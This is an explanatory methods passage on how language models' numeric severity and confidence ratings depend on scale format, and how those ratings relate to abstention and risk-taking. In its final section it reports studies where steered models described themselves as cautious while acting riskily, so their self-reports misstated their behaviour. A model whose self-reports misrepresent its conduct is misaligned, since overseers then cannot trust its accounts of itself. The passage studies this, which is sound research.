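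### Converting ratings to the same units

To compare scales, researchers convert each rating to a position between 0 and 1:

normalised rating = (rating − lowest value) ÷ (highest value − lowest value)

Severities of 5.8 on a scale from 0 to 10, 11.6 on a scale from 0 to 20, and 0.8 on a scale from −5 to +5 all become 0.58 when converted to a scale from 0 to 1. If the original scale is reversed, so that high numbers mean mild accidents, the researcher subtracts the converted value from 1.

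The frightening passage raised the severity rating from 5.8 to 6.9, or by 0.11 after conversion. The table shows the effect the same passage would have on other scales under three possible explanations: it changed the model's assessment, it made the model add 1.1 to any number it writes, or it pulled every number towards a point 73% of the way up the scale.

| Scale | Changed assessment | Habit of adding 1.1 | Pull towards 73% of the way up |
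|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | 5.8 → 6.9 | 5.8 → 6.9 | 5.8 → 6.9 |
| 0 to 20 | 11.6 → 13.8 | 11.6 → 12.7 | 11.6 → 13.8 |
| 0 to 10, reversed | 4.2 → 3.1 | 4.2 → 5.3 | 4.2 → 6.5 |

The longer scale detects a habit of adding 1.1, but not a tendency to choose numbers in the upper part of the scale. The reversed scale detects both, because a model that now judges the accidents to be worse should write lower numbers on it.

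The researcher needs ratings with and without the passage on every scale, because a model may give somewhat different normalised ratings on two scales and still show a rise of 0.11 on each. Each rating also needs its own request, because a model that has just written 6 out of 10 can convert that to 12 out of 20.

### How the numbers on a scale affect people

People treat the numbers on a scale as part of the question. In 1991 Schwarz, Knauper and colleagues, in *Rating Scales*, asked a representative sample of German adults to rate their success in life on an 11-point scale, from "not at all successful" to "extremely successful". When the numbers ran from 0 to 10, 34% chose a value between 0 and 5. When they ran from −5 to +5, only 13% chose an equivalent value, between −5 and 0. "Not at all successful" can mean a lack of success when it is labelled 0, but −5 suggests outright failure.

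Two further experiments in *Rating scales* repeated the finding and showed that other people drew different conclusions about a respondent from equivalent points on the two scales. A follow-up, *The Numeric Values of Rating Scales*, found the same pattern when people rated six politicians by post or by telephone.

The new numbers changed how people interpreted the question. In the four-step account of survey answers, interpretation comes before judgement, so the change affected more than reporting. Researchers can't assume that changing a scale leaves the assessment unchanged.

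An anchor is a number that people have seen or used just before they answer. According to Shane Frederick and Daniel Mochon's *scale distortion theory* (2012), it changes how people use a response scale, but not their view of what they are judging. Suppose someone estimates the weight of a raccoon in pounds and then the weight of a giraffe. After the raccoon, a thousand pounds may sound like a lot, so they give a lower figure for the giraffe than they otherwise would, while picturing the same animal. The theory predicts that their answers on other scales will stay the same. If the anchor had changed their view of the giraffe, those answers should change too.

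The same reasoning applies to a frightening passage that contains numbers. If the passage changes the model's severity ratings on a 0-to-10 scale but not the words the model uses for the same accidents, it more likely distorted the model's use of the scale than its assessment of them.

### More steps or fewer

If a model's ratings reflect a stable assessment, its normalised ratings should stay the same, apart from rounding, when the scale has more steps. A model that chooses numbers by habit should keep to a few favourites however many steps there are.

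*Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) tested this with confidence ratings. The six main models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered about 3,100 questions from three datasets on exam knowledge (MMLU), mathematics (GSM8K) and common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). Each model gave an answer and then rated its confidence with a whole number. In the main experiments, the prompt always described the lowest number as "no confidence at all" and the highest as "absolute certainty".

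On the usual scale from 0 to 100, each model's three most common numbers made up 78.2% to 92.1% of its ratings. No model used more than 28 of the 101 available numbers. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of 100 for 68.4% of its answers, but only 79% of those answers were right.

Dai and Wang then tried scales from 0 to 5, 10, 20 and 50, and added a seventh model. They compared the scales mainly by M-ratio, which is meant to measure how much of the information behind an answer is preserved in the confidence rating. The average M-ratio was 0.70 on the 0–5 scale, 0.77 on 0–10, 0.82 on 0–20, 0.77 on 0–50 and 0.76 on 0–100. All seven models had their highest M-ratio on 0–20. Their accuracy varied by less than one percentage point between scales, so better answers don't explain the differences in M-ratio.

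If the advantage of the 0–20 scale is real, models can distinguish between their answers more finely than their ratings on a 0–100 scale suggest. A tendency to favour certain numbers could be making the 0–100 ratings coarser. On MMLU, GPT-5.2 gave a multiple of five in 94.2% of its ratings on the 0–100 scale but in only 61.3% on the 0–20 scale. In the two models that Dai and Wang tested, the advantage was the same size at three temperatures.

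Dai and Wang's M-ratio is open to some doubt because they derived both d′ and meta-d′ from the confidence given to right and wrong answers, not from a choice between two options. Cacioli rejected a similar method because it leaves the ratio with no separate measure of performance to compare the ratings with.

Their cut-off for high confidence also falls in a different place on each scale. They counted normalised ratings above 0.9 as high, with 0.95 as an alternative. At 0.9, only the top number counts as high on the 0–5 and 0–10 scales, compared with the top two on 0–20 and the top ten on 0–100. AUROC would be a better test because it needs no cut-off, but the comparison between scales relies on meta-d′, M-ratio and calibration error. Calibration error fell by 0.02 to 0.04 on 0–20 in all six main models, but a lower average rating could produce this in overconfident models.

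The number of steps also affects ratings of qualities closer to severity. In *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, five models rated texts for toxicity, sentiment and political leaning, of which only toxicity resembles severity. The scales had 3, 5, 11 or 21 points. Some allowed decimals and others only whole numbers.

Switching between decimals and whole numbers moved the normalised ratings by an average of 0.146 on the 3-point scales and 0.078 on the 21-point scales. If assessments are evenly spread, rounding to the nearest whole number moves a rating by a quarter of a step on average, which is 0.125 on a 3-point scale and 0.0125 on a 21-point scale. Rounding could therefore explain most of the change on the 3-point scales but only a small part of the change on the 21-point scales. Chance variation probably accounts for some of the rest, since the three open models sampled their answers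 at a temperature of 1.

The study also tested why ratings change with the scale. If models had only a vague idea of what counts as toxic, a detailed rubric should have made their ratings more consistent, whereas it should have made little difference if they had trouble turning a judgement into a number. The rubrics changed the average shift in ratings between scales by no more than 0.007, which suggests that the difficulty is in turning judgements into numbers. However, the result would have been the same if the rubrics had failed to make the models' judgements more definite.

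*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared ratings by twelve graduate students and six models, who scored 150 items on scales from 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. The items came from six benchmarks. One covered toxic statements and another moral choices, both of which are somewhat like severity, and the other four covered matters such as the quality of summaries. Li and colleagues measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which equals 1 when the scores are identical and penalises differences in level as well as in order. Agreement between the average human and the average model was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.805 on 0–10 and 0.840 on 0–100. Agreement was also highest on the 0–5 scale for toxicity and for moral choices.

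Dai and Wang found 0–5 to be the worst scale, which looks like the opposite of this result. However, Li and colleagues allowed fractions, such as 3.7 out of 5, so their scales differed in their top number rather than in how precise an answer could be. People also used all three scales and agreed least with one another on 0–10, so the weak result for that scale may come partly from the human ratings. With 25 items per benchmark, differences of a few hundredths could also be due to chance.

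### Moving the end points

Suppose a model is 95% sure of an answer and writes 95 on a scale from 0 to 100. If its assessment stays the same and its ratings reflect that assessment, it should write 60 + 0.95 × 40 = 98 on a scale from 60 to 100. A model that writes 95 out of habit would write it again, even though 95 is only 87.5% of the way up the new scale.

When Dai and Wang raised the bottom of the scale from 0 to 20, the M-ratios hardly changed. When they raised it to 60, every model's M-ratio fell by 0.16 to 0.23. The models kept their ratings close to the top instead of spreading them over the new range.

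The middle 90% of GPT-5.2's confidence ratings covered 12.4 points on the 0–100 scale and about 3 points on the 60–100 scale, which fits neither simple prediction. On the 60–100 scale, the ratings would have covered about 5 points if the model had kept the same relative positions, and about 12 if it had kept the same numbers. One possible reason is that a confidence of 60 already has a meaning as a percentage, which conflicts with the instruction to use it for "no confidence at all". Severity numbers have no such outside meaning, so the same change might cause fewer problems for severity ratings.

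Scales with an unusual range test whether a model favors round numbers. On a scale from 0 to 73, a model that is 95% sure should write 69, while a model that favors round numbers would write 65 or 70. Only 20% of the whole numbers from 0 to 73 are multiples of five, but 71% to 83% of the models' ratings were. On a 0–100 scale, the share was higher, at 89% to 97%.

The models partly adapted to the new limits. Only 2% to 6% of their ratings on the 0–73 scale fell clearly outside the range, compared with 9% to 21% on a narrow scale from 3 to 38. Even replacing 100 with 97 as the top number lowered each model's M-ratio by 0.02, which suggests that 100 has a special role in confidence ratings.

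These habits make the fall in confidence from 92 to 78 harder to interpret. A small change in assessment may leave a model's rating at 95, while a slightly larger one moves it to 90 or 85, so the average can exaggerate a change in assessment or miss it. Repeating the experiment on a range such as 0 to 73 puts the model's favourite numbers at different positions on the scale. If the fall is about the same size on both scales, these habits are less likely to be the cause.

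### Reversing the direction

Reversal separates a shift that follows the meaning of a scale from a push towards higher numbers. Let *m* be the part of the rise in severity that follows the meaning, and *n* the part that comes from a push towards higher numbers. After the researcher has converted both results so that higher means more severe,

rise on the ordinary scale = m + n

rise on the reversed scale = m − n

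The average of the two rises is *m*, and half the difference between them is *n*. If severity rises by 0.11 on the ordinary scale and by 0.05 on the reversed one, *m* is 0.08 and *n* is 0.03. The calculation assumes that the push towards higher numbers is equally strong on both scales and that the model reads the reversed scale correctly.

In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Synthetic Participants in Video-Based Studies*, Shrestha, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen 3 Omni predict how 673 people would rate short videos from 1 to 7 on 17 items, such as boring to exciting. The ratings didn't concern confidence or severity. Gemini's predictions averaged 2.66, while the people's ratings averaged 3.51. Gemini still predicted low engagement when the researchers swapped the ends of the items, so a bias toward low numbers alone doesn't explain the gap. The paper gives no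 figures for the reversed version, so such a bias may still have contributed.

Qwen's ratings instead clustered near the middle of the scale. Reversing the scale can't help with this problem, because 4 is the midpoint of a 1-to-7 scale in either direction.

A model may also misread a reversed scale. Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, had two small open models answer survey questions as people from the 30 countries in a round of the European Social Survey. The questions covered attitudes and living conditions, so this study also didn't measure confidence or severity. For most of the 42 questions, the prompt gave the scale only as a range of numbers. Qwen 2.5-7B ranked the countries backwards on 11 questions, including 10 of the 13 where a higher number meant less of what the question asked about.

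Wang then repeated 22 of the questions, varying whether the prompt named the respondent's country and whether it described the ends of the scale in words. When the prompt gave only numbers, adding the country improved the ranking on ordinary questions and worsened it on reversed ones. When the prompt described the ends in words, adding the country improved the ranking on every ordinary question and on 8 of the 10 reversed ones in the main comparison. Llama 3.1-8B showed a similar pattern. The models apparently had the right associations with each country but interpreted some of the scales in reverse.

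A researcher who reversed a severity scale without describing its ends could make the same mistake. The model might write 6.9 because it treats 10 as the worst accident, and the conversion would turn this into a mild 0.31. The frightening passage would then appear to have made the accidents seem less severe. The prompt should describe both ends, and the test should include a few cases with an obvious rating, such as a grazed knee and a plane crash.

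Dai and Wang had GPT-5.2 rate its confidence on MMLU using a reversed scale, where low numbers meant certainty. The M-ratio fell only from 0.94 to 0.91, so GPT-5.2 seems to have used the reversed scale correctly. They don't report its mean confidence on that scale, which would have shown whether it was biased toward high numbers.

Even a perfect result on the reversal test doesn't show that the model's assessment changed. Suppose the frightening passage only makes the model more likely to choose whichever answer expresses concern. On the reversed scale it will write lower numbers, because those now mean "catastrophic". Severity will rise by 0.11 on both scales, just as it would if the model judged the accidents to be worse. In the equations, *m* includes both effects.

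### Negative numbers

Replacing a 0–10 scale with one from −5 to +5 keeps the number of steps and the direction the same. If the model's assessment is stable, a rating of 5.8 should become 0.8. But a model may take 0 to mean "not severe" and use only the upper half of the new scale. It would then give a rating of 2.9 (0.58 × 5), which converts to 0.79 on a 0–1 scale instead of 0.58.

Models seem to do something like this with toxicity. In *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, the instructions assigned the lowest score to texts with no toxicity, even when that score was negative. On scales that allowed decimals, models placed 47% to 52% of the texts in the top third when the scale was centred on zero, but only 12% to 22% when it had no negative numbers. Depending on which feature of the scale changed, 29% to 40% of the texts moved to a different third in the toxicity task, compared with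 8% to 10% in the sentiment task. Sentiment has a natural zero between negative and positive, whereas toxicity only runs from none to a lot.

Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, found the same kind of error when they compared models with people. Ten models rated about 500 sentences for toxicity and about 500 for sentiment on scales of 1 to 7, −3 to 3, 0 to 1 and 0 to 100. The researchers then converted all the ratings to the 1–7 scale. On the −3 to 3 scale, the models rated toxicity an average of 0.31 points higher than people did. With the model and prompt held fixed, changing the scale moved the average toxicity rating by as much as 0.93 points. Most of the variation came from the −3 to 3 scale. Switching scales typically changed the average toxicity rating by 0.19 points, but by only 0.07 points when that scale was excluded. For sentiment,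 the typical change was 0.06 points.

Vaugrante and Hagendorff's longer prompts reduced the error on the −3 to 3 scale, whereas rubrics made almost no difference in *Change the Number, Change the Answer*. This may be because Vaugrante and Hagendorff's longest prompt explained what each value on the scale meant, while the rubrics mainly explained what makes a text toxic. If the models have difficulty with the numbers, only explaining the values addresses it.

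For severity, a scale without negative numbers is safer. A researcher who uses both kinds should expect the passage to have a smaller effect on the signed scale. If the model uses only the upper half, a change in assessment from 0.58 to 0.69 moves its rating from 2.9 to 3.45, and the normalised rise is 0.055 instead of 0.11. The rise is smaller because the model uses only half the scale, so it doesn't show that half of the original effect came from a habit with numbers.

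### Words instead of numbers

The model can also rate the accidents by choosing a word such as "minor", "moderate", "serious", "severe" or "catastrophic". If the passage changed the model's assessment of the accidents, some of them should move from "serious" to "severe". If the passage only made the model write higher numbers, the words should stay the same.

Words have no fixed position between 0 and 1, so the formula doesn't apply. The researcher can instead work out which numbers the model pairs with which words when the passage is absent. Suppose the accidents that the model calls "serious" usually get a 6. If they are still "serious" after the passage but now get a 7, the passage has changed how the model uses the numbers. If the same accidents become "severe", the change extends beyond the numbers. When the set of words is coarse, a small change may not change which word the model picks,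 so the test needs some accidents close to the border between two words.

Some evidence suggests that self-ratings are stable across this change of format. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had 12 models rate their own work from 1 to 10 on confidence and six other qualities, including effort, ability and how pleasant the task was. They report that the ratings of the additional qualities did not depend on whether the models used numbers or words. This result doesn't cover ratings of scenario severity, and it doesn't establish that confidence ratings are equally stable.

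The effort rating is also useful because it runs in the opposite direction to confidence. Bhattacharyya and colleagues found that it often predicted failure better than confidence did, with higher effort ratings indicating wrong answers. If the frightening passage lowers a model's confidence rating and raises its effort rating, a general tendency to write lower numbers can't explain both changes, though a tendency to sound modest could.

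### Estimates without a top number

An open-ended estimate has no upper limit, so it avoids the crowding at the top of a scale. The researcher might tell the model that a reference accident counts as 10 and ask for a number for the warehouse fire based on its relative severity. Repeating the question with a different reference number tests whether the answers reflect the model's assessment. If the model considers the fire two and a half times as severe as the accident, it should answer 25 when the reference is 10 and 250 when the reference is 100. A model that answers 50 both times is following a habit with numbers, because 50 would make the fire five times as severe as the accident in the first case and half as severe in the second.

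Estimates of deaths or costs have no top number either, but they could still be distorted, because Frederick and Mochon applied scale distortion theory to objective units as well. If the frightening passage mentions a fire that killed 400 people, the model may give higher estimates of deaths without assessing the accident as worse. Its estimates of cost or days in hospital should then stay the same. Distortion of one scale could not easily explain a rise in all three estimates, unless the passage contained a large number for each.

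Dai and Wang, Li and colleagues, and Vaugrante and Hagendorff all used scales with fixed ends. Their findings therefore don't show whether models would give more stable ratings without an upper limit, or would just give other numbers too often, such as 50 and 1,000.

### Choosing between two cases

The model can also be asked which of two accidents is more severe, which requires no scale. If it has a stable assessment of severity, it should usually choose the accident it rated higher, especially when the ratings are far apart. If its ratings come mostly from a habit of using certain numbers, they will predict its choices poorly.

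If a passage makes all accidents seem worse to the model by the same amount, the researcher can detect this by pairing each accident with a misfortune that the passage gives no reason to reassess, such as a bankruptcy or a cancelled wedding. The model should then choose the accident as the worse of the two more often than it does without the passage.

The researcher can test confidence in a similar way, by comparing it with a known chance. A fair die has an 83% chance of showing 2 or more, which lies between the model's confidence ratings of 92 without the passage and 78 with it. The researcher can ask whether the model's answer is more likely to be right than the die is to show 2 or more. If the fall in confidence reflects a changed assessment, the model should tend to choose its answer when the passage is absent and the die when it is present. If it chooses its answer both times, the rating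 may have changed while the assessment stayed the same. The researcher should again ask each question with the options in both orders.

A tendency to sound alarmed or modest could also affect these choices. The model might choose the accident because it sounds more caring, or the die because it sounds humbler.

### When the new format changes the assessment

When two scales give different results, the model may have used them differently or may have judged the case differently. Format mattered in the ratings of money, where models that rated all the amounts together distinguished between them far more than models that rated one amount at a time. A list of words from "minor" to "catastrophic" might likewise lead a model to think about the worst possible accident when a scale from 0 to 10 would not. Asking for an estimate of deaths could make it consider details it would otherwise ignore.

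Li and colleagues had the same model rate the same items on three scales. The agreement between its ratings, measured by intraclass correlation, averaged 0.949 for toxic statements but only 0.740 for replies in conversations, a more open-ended task. They conclude that on ambiguous tasks the scale can change how a model applies the criteria, not just where it places its scores. A simpler possible explanation is that the replies were similar in quality. The same small inconsistencies between ratings reduce intraclass correlation more when the items differ little from one another.

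To learn whether the scale changes the effect of the frightening passage, the researcher has to combine the two manipulations, as Wang did with the country name and the description of the scale. If rated severity rises by about 0.11 on the ordinary, reversed and odd-numbered scales, and the model also picks stronger words for the accidents, a habit with numbers is unlikely to explain the rise.

If severity rises by 0.11 on the scale from 0 to 10 but the chosen words don't change, there are two possible explanations. The model may judge the accidents the same way but give them higher numbers. Or being asked for a number may lead it to consider each accident more closely, so that the passage affects its judgment in a way it doesn't when the model only picks a word. Both explanations predict the same answers on both scales, so the ratings alone aren't enough to tell which is right.

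## Comparing ratings with what the model does

Researchers can also measure a model's assessments through its behaviour, without a rating scale. A model can withhold an answer, turn down a bet or send the only ambulance to one accident rather than another without writing a rating, so a tendency to write 95 can't affect the result. If the frightening passage lowers stated confidence from 92 to 78 and also makes the model withhold more answers, a tendency to write certain numbers can't explain both changes.

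Actions, like ratings, are indirect evidence of the model's assessment. The model uses one rule to turn an assessment into an action and another, the reporting rule, to turn it into a number. The passage can change either rule. Comparing actions with ratings is still useful, because a changed assessment should affect both, while a change to only one rule should affect only one of them.

### Suitable tasks

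The simplest task for testing confidence lets the model either answer or say "I don't know", with a stated reward for a correct answer and penalty for a wrong one. The researcher can also offer a bet on the answer. A fixed bet that the model can only accept or refuse is better than letting it choose how many points to stake, which would bring back the problem of the model favouring certain numbers.

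To test severity ratings, researchers can have the model choose which of two accidents gets the only available ambulance. The ambulance should be able to help about equally in both, since a sensible dispatcher may pass over the more severe accident if nothing can be done there. The choice can't reveal a shift that affects both accidents equally, unless the model can also hold the ambulance for a later call. The experiments described below concern confidence, risk-taking and models' own harmfulness, so they don't show how well this test would work for the severity of scenarios.

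The rating and the decision need separate requests, because a model asked for both together may make one consistent with the other. Asking for the rating can also change the decision. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5 mini factual questions with a prompt that rewarded abstaining. The model answered 56% of the questions when it also had to state its confidence, and 25% when it didn't.

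### The abstention threshold

Suppose a correct answer earns *R* points, a wrong one costs *L* points, and abstaining earns *A*. If the model's answer has probability *p* of being right, answering is worth pR − (1 − p)L on average. A model that maximises its expected points should answer when this is at least *A*, which rearranges to

p ≥ (A + L) ÷ (R + L)

If a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses L points and abstaining earns nothing, the confidence threshold for answering is L ÷ (1 + L). *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) derives this formula. When a wrong answer loses one point, the threshold is 0.5, which *TIAR* (2026) also notes for a reward scheme used in training.

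The table applies the rule to an answer with a confidence of 92 before the frightening passage and 78 after it. The last two columns give the expected points from answering.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Threshold | At 92% confidence | At 78% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | +0.84 | +0.56 |
| 4 | 80% | +0.60 | −0.10 |
| 9 | 90% | +0.20 | −1.20 |
| 19 | 95% | −0.60 | −3.40 |

With a penalty of 4 for a wrong answer, the model should answer before the passage (expected score 0.92 − 0.08 × 4 = 0.60) and abstain after it (0.78 − 0.22 × 4 = −0.10). A penalty of 1 or 19 would be uninformative, because the best decision is the same before and after the passage.

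The researcher can try many penalties to find the one at which the model stops answering. That penalty should be 0.92 ÷ 0.08 = 11.5 points for a confidence of 92, and about 3.5 points for a confidence of 78. If the model stops at about 11.5 points in both conditions, the passage has probably changed only the model's stated confidence.

### Ratings that predict decisions better than correctness

Kumaran tested how closely models' stated confidence matches their later decisions to stand by an answer. In the main experiment, Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen 3 235B answered 2,000 four-option factual questions from the SimpleQA benchmark and 500 harder ten-option questions from MMLU-Pro. They answered without written reasoning.

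In the first phase, each model chose an option. In a separate request, Kumaran then showed the model the question and its answer and asked how likely the answer was to be right. The model picked one of ten labelled classes, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", and in another request gave a number from 0 to 100. Kumaran also calculated token confidence from the probabilities of the options, using other questions to calibrate it.

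In the second phase, the model received the question and its answer again, without its rating, and either sent the answer to a fictitious user or abstained. The first phase had not mentioned this choice. Abstention rates ranged from 6% to 83% across the eight combinations of model and dataset, and every model withheld wrong answers more often than correct ones.

Kumaran then calculated two AUROCs for each confidence measure, one for separating correct answers from wrong ones and one for separating the answers the model sent from those it withheld. The difference between them is

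gap = AUROC for abstention − AUROC for correctness

Stated confidence predicted what the model would do much better than it predicted whether the answer was right. For the labelled classes, the median gap was +0.13, and it exceeded 0.05 in seven of the eight combinations. For the 0-to-100 ratings, the median gap was +0.20, leaving out Gemma 4 on MMLU-Pro, where more than 98% of the ratings were 100. Token confidence predicted both about equally well, with a median gap of only +0.018.

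The abstention prompt warned that some questions had no correct option and that it was "better to be safe than sorry". Without this warning, the models abstained less, but the pattern was the same. It also held for four reasoning models on four benchmarks, with a median gap of +0.16 for labelled classes. That result is a little harder to interpret because the reasoning models saw their earlier reasoning when rating an answer and when deciding whether to send it, so a doubt expressed in that reasoning could have affected both.

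### Could a threshold alone produce the gap?

A gap of this kind doesn't prove that stated confidence reflects anything besides an estimate of correctness. Suppose a model rates 50 answers at 90 and 50 at 60, and its ratings are perfectly calibrated, so 45 of the first group and 30 of the second are right. If the model withholds every answer rated below 75, its ratings predict abstention perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. Their AUROC for correctness is only 0.70, because some answers rated 90 are wrong and many rated 60 are right. The gap is 0.30, larger than the medians in Kumaran's experiment, even though the ratings are only estimates of correctness.

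Kumaran addresses this objection by subtracting the part of each rating that token confidence can predict, which leaves a *residual*. Suppose two answers have the same token confidence, and answers at that level usually get a rating of 75. If the model rates one 85 and the other 65, the residuals are +10 and −10. Kumaran argues that if stated confidence is only a noisy estimate of correctness, the residuals should be noise and predict neither correctness nor abstention.

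For the labelled classes, the residuals still predicted abstention in all eight combinations, with a median AUROC of 0.64. Their median AUROC for correctness was 0.49, which is no better than chance. When Kumaran instead removed from token confidence the part that the ratings could predict, the remainder still predicted both correctness (0.69) and abstention (0.63). Kumaran concludes that stated confidence partly reflects a readiness to commit to the answer, separate from the evidence that it is right.

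The argument assumes that errors in the rating don't also affect the decision. But a model might misjudge an answer because it contains a familiar-sounding name, then rate it too highly and send it to the user. The residuals would again predict abstention but not correctness. The analysis therefore can't distinguish a separate readiness to commit from a mistaken assessment that affects both the rating and the decision. Kumaran does allow that a subjective estimate can count as confidence even if it is inaccurate.

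Either way, the result helps with the problem of reporting. The rating differences that token confidence doesn't explain also predict a decision that involves no rating scale, so they are not just quirks of how a model writes numbers or picks labels.

Kumaran also used steering to test whether an internal state linked to stated confidence affects the decision to abstain. For Gemma 4, Kumaran computed a direction from the difference in activations between the 100 answers with the highest stated confidence and the 100 with the lowest, then removed the part that overlapped with a similar direction for token confidence. The model abstained more often when it was steered towards low confidence while deciding whether to answer 200 other questions. Steering it towards high confidence reduced abstention, but the effect was smaller, perhaps because Gemma 4 withheld only about 15% of its answers without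 steering. Since the direction came from the first phase, before the model could abstain, it can't simply encode the choice of the "abstain" option.

### Following a threshold that the researcher states

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) tested both a model's confidence and the rule by which the model acts on it. GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B answered 1,000 factual questions, first with four options and then with abstention as a fifth. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions, and its accuracy on the rest was 69.1%, compared with 63.7% when it had to answer everything. Its token confidence from the first round predicted abstention far better than question difficulty did. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of about 77%.

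Gemma 3 abstained 66.5% of the time when steered most strongly towards low confidence and 7.0% of the time when steered most strongly towards high confidence. In a statistical analysis, 67.1% of steering's effect came through changes in confidence and 26.2% through changes in the rule linking confidence to abstention.

These percentages probably overstate how cleanly the experiment separates the two. The researchers built the steering direction from the difference between the model's confidence in its best answer and the probability it gave to the fifth option, abstaining. Their measure of changed confidence also included that probability. Steering that makes the fifth option more likely will raise abstention almost by definition, whatever the model has judged about its answer. Kumaran's later experiment with Gemma 4 avoids this problem.

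In the last phase, the models were told to abstain whenever their confidence was below a stated threshold, from 0% to 100%. All four abstained more as the threshold rose but didn't apply it exactly. When GPT-4o's token confidence was 80%, it was equally likely to answer or abstain at a threshold of about 46%, so it withheld many answers it had been told to give. Each extra point of confidence offset a threshold increase of 1.80 points for GPT-4o, 1.05 for DeepSeek and 0.66 for Gemma 3, where exact compliance would give 1.

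Stated confidence also predicted abstention in all four models, even after the researchers controlled for token confidence, but it was worse than token confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones.

### Ignoring penalties

Wang, Zhou and colleagues reached a more pessimistic conclusion when they told the models the penalty for errors instead of a confidence threshold. Ten models, including Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, answered questions from three benchmarks, the hardest being Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level problems. A correct answer earned one point, abstaining earned nothing, and an error lost 0.1 to 100 points, depending on the penalty set. The rational threshold for answering therefore ranged from 9% to 99% confidence.

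The models' stated confidence hardly changed with the penalty, as it should, since a penalty for errors doesn't make an answer less likely to be right. But their decisions hardly changed either. On Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5 nano stated a mean confidence of 51% when the penalty was 10 or more, which put the threshold at 91% or higher. Its decisions matched the ones implied by its own ratings only 19% of the time. When Wang and colleagues instead made the decisions by applying the threshold to its ratings, its average score, scaled for the size of the penalty, rose from −0.688 to −0.004. All ten models would have scored better this way. Telling the models to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference.

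It seems more likely that the models had a strong habit of answering than that their ratings understated their confidence. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a model's "true" probability may fit its decisions better than its stated one does. But to justify answering at a penalty of 100, a model would have to be 99% sure of nearly every answer to some of the hardest questions available. The points also had no consequences for the model outside the prompt, so ignoring them doesn't show that it lacked an assessment to act on.

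### Do the results conflict?

The findings are compatible. Kumaran's two experiments show that, when the instructions stay the same, models tend to withhold the answers they are less confident in. Wang and colleagues show that models don't move their confidence cut-off when the penalty changes. A model that always withheld answers below 40% confidence would fit both results.

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues also stated the threshold in the prompt as a percentage, while the models in the penalty experiment had to derive it. With the original instructions, Gemma 3 abstained on fewer than 5% of the questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers tried 20 paraphrases of the instructions and kept the one that produced 100% abstention at a threshold of 100%. They also left a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, out of the analysis because it abstained only 4% of the time when abstaining was optional.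 The experiments therefore show that confidence can guide abstention in models that readily abstain, but not that every model uses it this way under every prompt.

*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) reviews experiments in which how abstention was offered mattered more than the stakes. In one, an instruction to abstain had more effect than the size of the penalty. In another, leading models refused more often as the penalty rose, but not in the way that would have maximised their reward. They chose better when they made the decision on its own, or when the researchers split the task into answering, estimating confidence and calculating the expected value.

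Zong and colleagues found that rewarding a model for abstaining works better than penalizing it for errors, which failed. After each abstention, they made the model give its best guess to see whether the answer it had withheld was right. The table shows how GPT-5 mini responded when they multiplied one payoff at a time by 100. The thresholds come from the formula above.

| Correct / wrong / abstain | Rational threshold | Wrong answers withheld | Correct answers given |
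|---|---|---|---|
| +1 / −1 / +0.4 | 70% | 48.1% | 90.0% |
| +100 / −1 / +0.4 | 1.4% | 40.0% | 94.2% |
| +1 / −100 / +0.4 | 99.4% | 47.4% | 90.6% |
| +1 / −1 / +40 | never answer | 77.6% | 67.7% |

The hundredfold penalty had almost no effect on GPT-5 mini. The large reward for abstaining had a clear effect, but the model still gave about two thirds of its correct answers. It should always have abstained, since abstaining earned 40 points and a correct answer earned only one. GPT-5 mini therefore responds to payoffs without calculating the best decision, and a researcher can't infer its exact confidence from its choices.

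This makes the switching penalties of 11.5 and 3.5 points unreliable in practice for the frightening passage. It is safer to keep one set of payoffs that produces moderate abstention and compare the abstention rate with and without the passage.

### Moving ratings and behaviour separately

In the abstention experiments, the rating and the decision were about the same answer. Ratings of a model's general tendencies are less closely linked to its behaviour. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) steered four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and compared what the models said about taking risks with what they did. The models completed a general personality questionnaire and another about willingness to do risky things, and played two games from psychology. In one game, the player turns over cards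 for points but may hit a losing card. In the other, the player pumps up a balloon that earns more with each pump but may burst.

The researchers built steering directions in nine ways and applied each one at the same strength in both the questionnaires and the games. They counted an effect only if it was well outside the range that random directions produced.

Directions built from descriptions of risk-taking people or broader personality profiles changed the self-reports in 31 of 40 tests but changed behaviour in none of 40. Directions built from the models' own choices in the games changed behaviour in all 16 tests but had only weak, inconsistent effects on self-reports. Directions built from instructions for the games, such as "Take maximum risks", often changed both. However, only 32% of their effect on behaviour remained when the researchers removed superficial cues, such as a preference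 for larger quantities.

Kocielnik and colleagues then combined a direction that moved self-reports with one that moved behaviour. When both pointed towards more risk or both towards less, self-reports and behaviour moved together in 91% of cases. When one was reversed, they moved in opposite directions in 69% to 89% of cases, depending on the model, so a model could describe itself as more cautious while taking more risks. The researchers conclude that "Output agreement alone is weak evidence of a shared disposition."

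This is good evidence that a model's self-reports can fail to match its behaviour, but weaker evidence about how often that happens without steering. The behavioural directions were also narrow. A direction built from one game kept only 7% of its effect in the other, so it may have encoded something like "turn over more cards" rather than a liking for risk. If so, there was little reason to expect it to change the model's answers to a questionnaire about investments or dangerous sports.

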